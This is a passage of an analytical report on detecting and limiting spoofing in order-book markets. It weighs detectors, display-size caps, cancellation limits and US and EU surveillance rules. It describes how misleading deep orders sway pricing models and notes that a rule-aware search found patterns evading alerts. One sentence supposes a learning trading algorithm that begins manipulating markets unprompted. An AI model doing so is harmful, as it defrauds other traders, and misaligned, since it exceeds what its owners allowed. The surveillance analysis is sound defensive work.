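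A model's owner can see the model's output, which even the exchange cannot. For each large deep order, the owner can recompute the forecast without that order and store the difference. Suppose the 500-share order at 9.97 turns the forecast from flat to up, the owner buys, and the forecast drops back when the order disappears. The owner then has a record of an episode worth examining.

The reversal alone is weak evidence of manipulation, since a model that uses depth will usually react when any large order leaves the book, honest or not. A better test is whether the model owner's purchases after large deep buy orders did worse than purchases on equally strong forecasts without such an order. The comparison should include large orders that stayed in the book, because honest buyers tend to cancel when bad news arrives. The price then falls, so purchases made just before a cancellation will lose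 money even without manipulation.

The owner faces the same noise as an adversary who probes the market. If purchases that followed large deep orders did one half-spread worse than comparison trades when measured a minute after the trade, an owner trading Microsoft at the volatility that *TradeGauntlet* measured would need about 240 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the orders misled the model in only a tenth of those purchases, the average difference would be a tenth as large and the owner would need about 24,000 of each.

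### A score for orders that could have paid

Fabre and Challet turned their price model into a detector that needs no trader identities. For every new order on Coinbase, it calculates whether the order would lower the expected cost for a trader with $100 of bitcoin to sell (or to buy, if the new order is a sell). The calculation takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per order, fast enough for live use.

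The test covered 88 million orders, of which 8.6 million were large ($4,500 or more). The score flagged 31% of the large orders. The paper dates these orders to December 2024, but its data description covers only December 2022. The table compares averages for large orders. A price move counts as positive if the price rose after a buy order or fell after a sell order.

| Large orders | Distance from best price | Size | Price move over the next second |
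|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7.45 basis points | $25,291 | 0.15 basis points |
| Not flagged | 4.06 basis points | $15,980 | 0.05 basis points |

The 31% figure is the share of large orders that could have benefited a spoofer, not an estimate of how much spoofing took place. An order qualifies if its expected gain to a spoofer is positive, however small, and an honest investor's order can qualify as easily as a manipulator's. On a $100 sale, filling a resting order instead of sending a market order saves only five cents in fees. The model also understates how often misleading orders fill, which probably makes too many of them look profitable.

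The score depends on size and distance, so it is not surprising that flagged orders are larger and deeper, although Fabre and Challet cite these differences in the table as support for their method. The price moves are better evidence because they show that the network's forecasts contain some information, though not that the orders caused the moves. Fabre and Challet also present eight episodes in which flagged orders came in bursts of similar round sizes and trades followed on the other side of the book. Those are reasonable places to start an investigation, but they chose the examples, and we cannot tell from the data whether a single trader placed each burst.

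The number of alerts is also a practical problem. Flagging 31% of large orders produces about 2.7 million alerts over four days, nearly eight a second. An exchange could use the score to narrow a search, for example to accounts that repeatedly place flagged orders and then trade on the other side. A model's owner cannot do this with anonymous data, but could tell the exchange when the most costly episodes occurred.

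### Detectors that learn from examples

Another approach is to train a detector on known manipulation. *Detecting Layering and Spoofing in Markets* (Do and Putniņš, 2023) uses prosecuted cases, according to Fabre and Challet. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (Lin and Yang, 2025) inserts artificial spoofing into one day of Nasdaq data for Cisco, Tesla and Intel. Each episode combines a genuine order on one side of the book with 10 to 15 misleading orders spread over the five nearest levels on the other.

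Their detector works in three stages. First, a neural network compresses the five levels of the order book into a short list of numbers. A second network combines these numbers with measures such as recent cancellations to produce a description of each sequence. It is trained by contrastive learning to give manipulated sequences descriptions that are similar to each other and different from those of normal sequences. Finally, a standard outlier detector, fitted only to normal sequences, flags unusual descriptions.

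The best version of the detector found 95% of the manipulated orders, but 60% of its alerts were false. The share of false alerts depends heavily on how common manipulation is. In the test data, 5% of orders were manipulated, and the detector flagged about 7.5% of the normal ones. If only 0.03% of orders were manipulated, as in the training data, then in every million orders it would find 286 of the 300 manipulated ones and raise about 75,000 false alerts, so only about one alert in 260 would be correct.

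Lin and Yang conclude that manipulation behind the best price is harder to detect, but their results don't show that it is much harder. Their main accuracy score, which combines precision and the share of manipulation found, fell from 0.675 for all five levels to 0.451 for levels two to five, but that score drops automatically when there are fewer manipulated orders to find. The chance that the detector ranks a random manipulated order above a random normal one doesn't depend on how many orders are manipulated, and it barely changed, from 0.975 to 0.973.

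Adding depth data raised the main score only when the data was compressed. The score was 0.508 with no order book levels in the input, 0.470 with the raw prices and sizes of five levels, and 0.675 with the compressed version.

The way Lin and Yang inserted the episodes may have made detection easier. Their stated rule requires the best buy price to be at least 0.08% above the best sell price, which cannot happen in a normal order book. They presumably meant the reverse, a spread of at least 0.08%. That is more than two cents for a $27 stock, and such stocks usually have a one-cent spread, so the detector may have partly learned to recognize wide spreads.

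### Why accuracy is hard to judge

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need to know which orders were manipulative, but there are few reliable labels. Some insert artificial spoofing so that they know where it is, but a detector may learn patterns specific to the program that inserted it. They also label any real spoofing in the original data as normal trading. Lin and Yang chose a day with no reported manipulation, but some may have gone unreported.

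Testing a detector on prosecuted cases can make it look better than it is, because those cases leave out the traders nobody caught. Suppose a market has 100 spoofing episodes and regulators know about 20. A detector flags 18 of those and 10 of the other 80. Measured against the known cases, it finds 90% of spoofing, but it actually finds 28%. The 10 unknown episodes it flagged would count as false alerts.

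An exchange could get a better estimate by having investigators review a random sample of trading sessions, including ones that no detector flagged, but this would be expensive. If one session in a thousand is manipulative, investigators would have to review 20,000 to find about 20 examples, and they would still disagree about intent in some of them.

### False alerts on an honest market maker

*TradeGauntlet* avoids the label problem by simulating both manipulative and honest traders. Its learned detector is a logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of its inputs. The inputs are seven measures of an account's trading session, such as the share of displayed size it cancelled and the size of its largest display relative to normal depth. The researchers compared the detector with a simple order-to-trade ratio, which divides the number of orders and cancellations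 by the number of trades.

| Detector | Manipulative sessions flagged | Large market maker's sessions flagged | Other honest traders' sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-to-trade ratio | 1,816 of 2,400 | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
| Learned detector | 2,400 of 2,400 | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 |

The study also included fixed alert rules. A search program that knew the rules found order patterns that benefited from the price response without triggering an alert.

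The learned detector scored perfectly, but it was trained and tested on the same family of manipulative strategies. Its most important input was the share of an account's trades made with market orders. All the manipulative sessions traded with market orders, while the honest programs mostly left resting orders for others to trade against. This difference is less reliable outside the test data, because an honest investor in a hurry uses market orders and the adversary in the worked example sells through a resting order.

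The researchers set the detector's threshold to allow at most 5% false alerts across the honest training sessions. In the test, it flagged 3% of all honest sessions, but every false alert was on the large market maker, which replaces its quotes often. An average false-alert rate can therefore hide a much higher rate for one type of trader. With only 100 sessions, the market maker's true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 23%.

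If one session in a thousand were manipulative and the honest sessions resembled this mix, the detector would raise about 30 false alerts for each correct one. An investigator could handle that rate of false alerts for a few hundred accounts, but an exchange that automatically suspended every flagged account would mostly suspend honest ones.

Fixed rules can also cause false alerts because of coincidences in timing. One honest market maker in the study triggered them in 39 of 40 sessions. When it waited 20 seconds longer between quote replacements, it triggered them in none, because its cancellations then fell outside the time window that the rules examined. Measured accuracy also depends on which honest traders are tested. A trader who only buys cannot trigger a rule that requires a fill on the opposite side from the cancelled orders, so its lack of alerts is not evidence that the rule is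 accurate.

### Capping one account's displayed size

An exchange or broker can reject orders that would take an account's displayed size above a limit, rather than detect misleading orders afterwards. *TradeGauntlet* tests a cap on the total size an account may display on one side of the book. A 2× cap allows up to twice the typical size at the best price, where the typical size excludes the account's own orders.

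In the example book, a 2× cap limits the adversary to 200 shares. An order of that size raises the unweighted imbalance to 0.17, compared with 0.33 for the 500-share order. Splitting the 200 shares across levels gains the adversary nothing, although it could get around the per-level cap that a model's owner might use. But a model's owner cannot impose the 2× cap, so the exchange or broker must apply it to all accounts that one trader controls.

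The adversary's gain is how much better it did when prices responded to displayed orders than when they did not. The table gives this gain per session, in tick-lots (one tick of price on one lot), for the best order pattern found by search under each limit. The strong response is an assumption, while the others come from the imbalance slopes of Microsoft and Intel. The capped columns also include limits on single orders and on cancellations.

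| Price response | Orders that move the price | No limits | 2× cap | 1× cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | All | 9.68 | 6.24 | 3.32 |
| Strong | Within three ticks of the best price | 7.30 | 6.12 | 2.96 |
| Microsoft | All | 4.48 | 2.54 | 1.37 |
| Microsoft | Within three ticks of the best price | 2.84 | 3.06 | 1.58 |
| Intel | Within three ticks of the best price | 2.42 | 1.84 | 1.06 |

When orders at any distance moved the price, the 2× cap removed 36% of the gain under the strong response and 43% under Microsoft's. When only near orders moved the price, the cap removed 16% under the strong response and nothing under Microsoft's, where the gain was slightly higher with the cap because the search was imperfect. Under the strong response, the capped gain was almost the same in both cases, at 6.24 and 6.12. The cap seems mainly to remove what the adversary earns by displaying a lot of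 extra size deep in the book, where orders seldom fill, and there is less of that gain to remove when deep orders don't affect the price.

A cap may therefore protect a pricing model that weights deep levels heavily more than it protects market prices. Prices in the ABIDES simulation did not respond more to larger displays, so a 2× cap would have made little difference to them. But it would limit how far displays could move a model's forecast that rises steadily with imbalance.

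If a model's owner trades only when the imbalance passes a threshold, a cap can give complete protection or none, depending on the threshold. *TradeGauntlet* also simulated prices that moved only when the imbalance passed a set level. With a 2× cap, a fixed pattern of misleading orders gained nothing when that level was 0.4, but earned 48 tick-lots, the most it could earn, when the level was 0.2. An owner who knows the exchange's cap could set the threshold above the imbalance that a single account can create, but this works only if the book is otherwise balanced. When genuine orders already favor one side, a smaller misleading order is enough to pass the threshold.

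These gains from the price response only reduced the adversary's losses. Its strategies still lost between 16 and 25 tick-lots a session overall in nearly every setting, because they paid the spread on their market orders. Honest traders also benefit from the response, so a cap that weakens it also reduces their gains. A patient market maker in the simulation gained 10.7 tick-lots from it under Microsoft's slope, more than any of the adversary's strategies did.

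A cap can also make surveillance look better than it is. One of the study's alert rules can raise an alert only when an account displays at least three times normal depth. Under a 2× cap, no account can reach that size, so the rule never raises an alert. A supervisor who introduced the cap and saw these alerts fall to zero could not tell from that whether manipulation had stopped or whether the rule worked.

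### What the limits cost honest traders

The researchers ran five honest trading programs under each cap, without the cancellation limit. Two filled a large order gradually, and three made markets.

| Honest trader | Effect of 2× cap | Effect of 1× cap |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer on a fixed schedule | None | Fills 20 percentage points less of its order |
| Buyer using small slices | None | Fills 8 percentage points less of its order |
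| Small market maker | None | None |
| Large market maker | Volume rises slightly | Loses almost all its volume |
| Patient market maker | Loses 31% of its volume | Loses almost all its volume |

The 1× cap cuts the adversary's gain by roughly half or more, but it drives large market makers out. That could thin the book, which would make an order of any given size more influential. The simulation held the depth of the other orders constant, so it did not measure this effect.

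It is unclear how much the 2× cap hurt the market makers. The patient market maker traded 31% less, but its profit did not measurably change, and it held a smaller and presumably safer inventory. The large market maker earned about 0.12 ticks less per lot because the cap moved its quotes away from the best price, but its total profit did not measurably change either.

The researchers also had language models act as honest traders. As a market maker, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed about 15% less two-sided trading under the full set of limits. Only 9 of its 89 rejected orders broke the cap, while another 63 broke a separate rule against resting orders at more than two price levels on one side. Relaxing the cap would therefore help such a trader less than relaxing the price-level rule.

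**Cancellation limits.** The cancellation limit in the study blocks new orders from an account that has cancelled more than 90% of its orders over the past half hour, once the account has placed at least 20. In 12-minute sessions, the large market maker's volume rose slightly with the 2× cap alone but fell 9% with both the cap and the cancellation limit. In separate one-hour sessions, the two limits together cut its volume from 301 lots to 74. The cancellation limit blocked the market maker in every session, let it resume and then blocked it again.

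That is a large burden for little protection. Without a cap on the total, the cancellation limit and the limits on single orders reduced the adversary's gain from 9.78 to 8.24 tick-lots under the strong response, and did not reduce it under Microsoft's or Intel's response. High cancellation rates distinguished Sarao and the Mizuho traders from others in their markets, so they are useful evidence in an investigation, but an automatic limit on cancellations seems to penalize market makers more than manipulators.

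### What US and EU rules require

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation requires exchanges, and firms that professionally arrange or execute trades, to monitor for suspicious orders and report them. A 2017 regulation known as RTS 6 also requires firms that trade by algorithm to have an automated surveillance system that can replay past orders.

A companion regulation, RTS 9, requires each trading venue to set a maximum order-to-trade ratio and check its members against it. The ratio is the number of orders divided by the number of trades, minus one, so a member that submits 6,600 orders and completes 100 trades has a ratio of 65. A second version uses volume instead of counts. Because each venue chooses its own maximum, the same behavior can be acceptable on one exchange and a breach on another. *TradeGauntlet* uses a simplified ratio, so its error rates are only a rough guide to how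 the official one would perform.

US federal rules set no comparable maximum. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to check orders against risk limits before sending them to an exchange, but *TradeGauntlet* notes that the rule does not prescribe caps or cancellation limits like those in the study. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, requires them to supervise trading (Rule 3110) and bans a pattern of disruptive quoting over several price levels (Rule 5210). Futures exchanges must monitor their own markets.

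Exchange rules can cover more conduct than the federal ban on spoofing. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2026) against Hertshten Group, a trading firm, cites a duty to supervise employees and a rule against messages sent with intent to disrupt trading or with reckless disregard for their effect on it. FX News Group's *CME Group fines prop trading firm Hertshten Group* reports that messages from the firm and from analysts at its Indian subsidiary, starting before the market opened, caused abnormal prices and volumes in several markets. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. The case did not depend on deep orders, but a recklessness standard could matter for the owner of a learning algorithm that starts to manipulate the market without instructions.

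CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange where Sarao traded, issued 127 disciplinary notices in 2025 and 120 in 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *CME Group Disciplinary Activity Remained Steady in 2025*. Total penalties in 2025 were the second lowest since 2018. Notices about disruptive practices, the category that includes spoofing, fell sharply, while recordkeeping notices rose. From 2018 to 2025, CME Group issued 962 notices and imposed more than $81 million in penalties, an average of about $84,000 a notice.

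The drop in disruptive-practice notices could mean that traders spoofed less, that they became harder to catch, or that CME Group's investigators focused on other violations. Notices can also come long after the conduct. A 2026 notice against Hertshten Group concerned messages from July 2024, so the 2025 figures partly reflect what traders did in earlier years.
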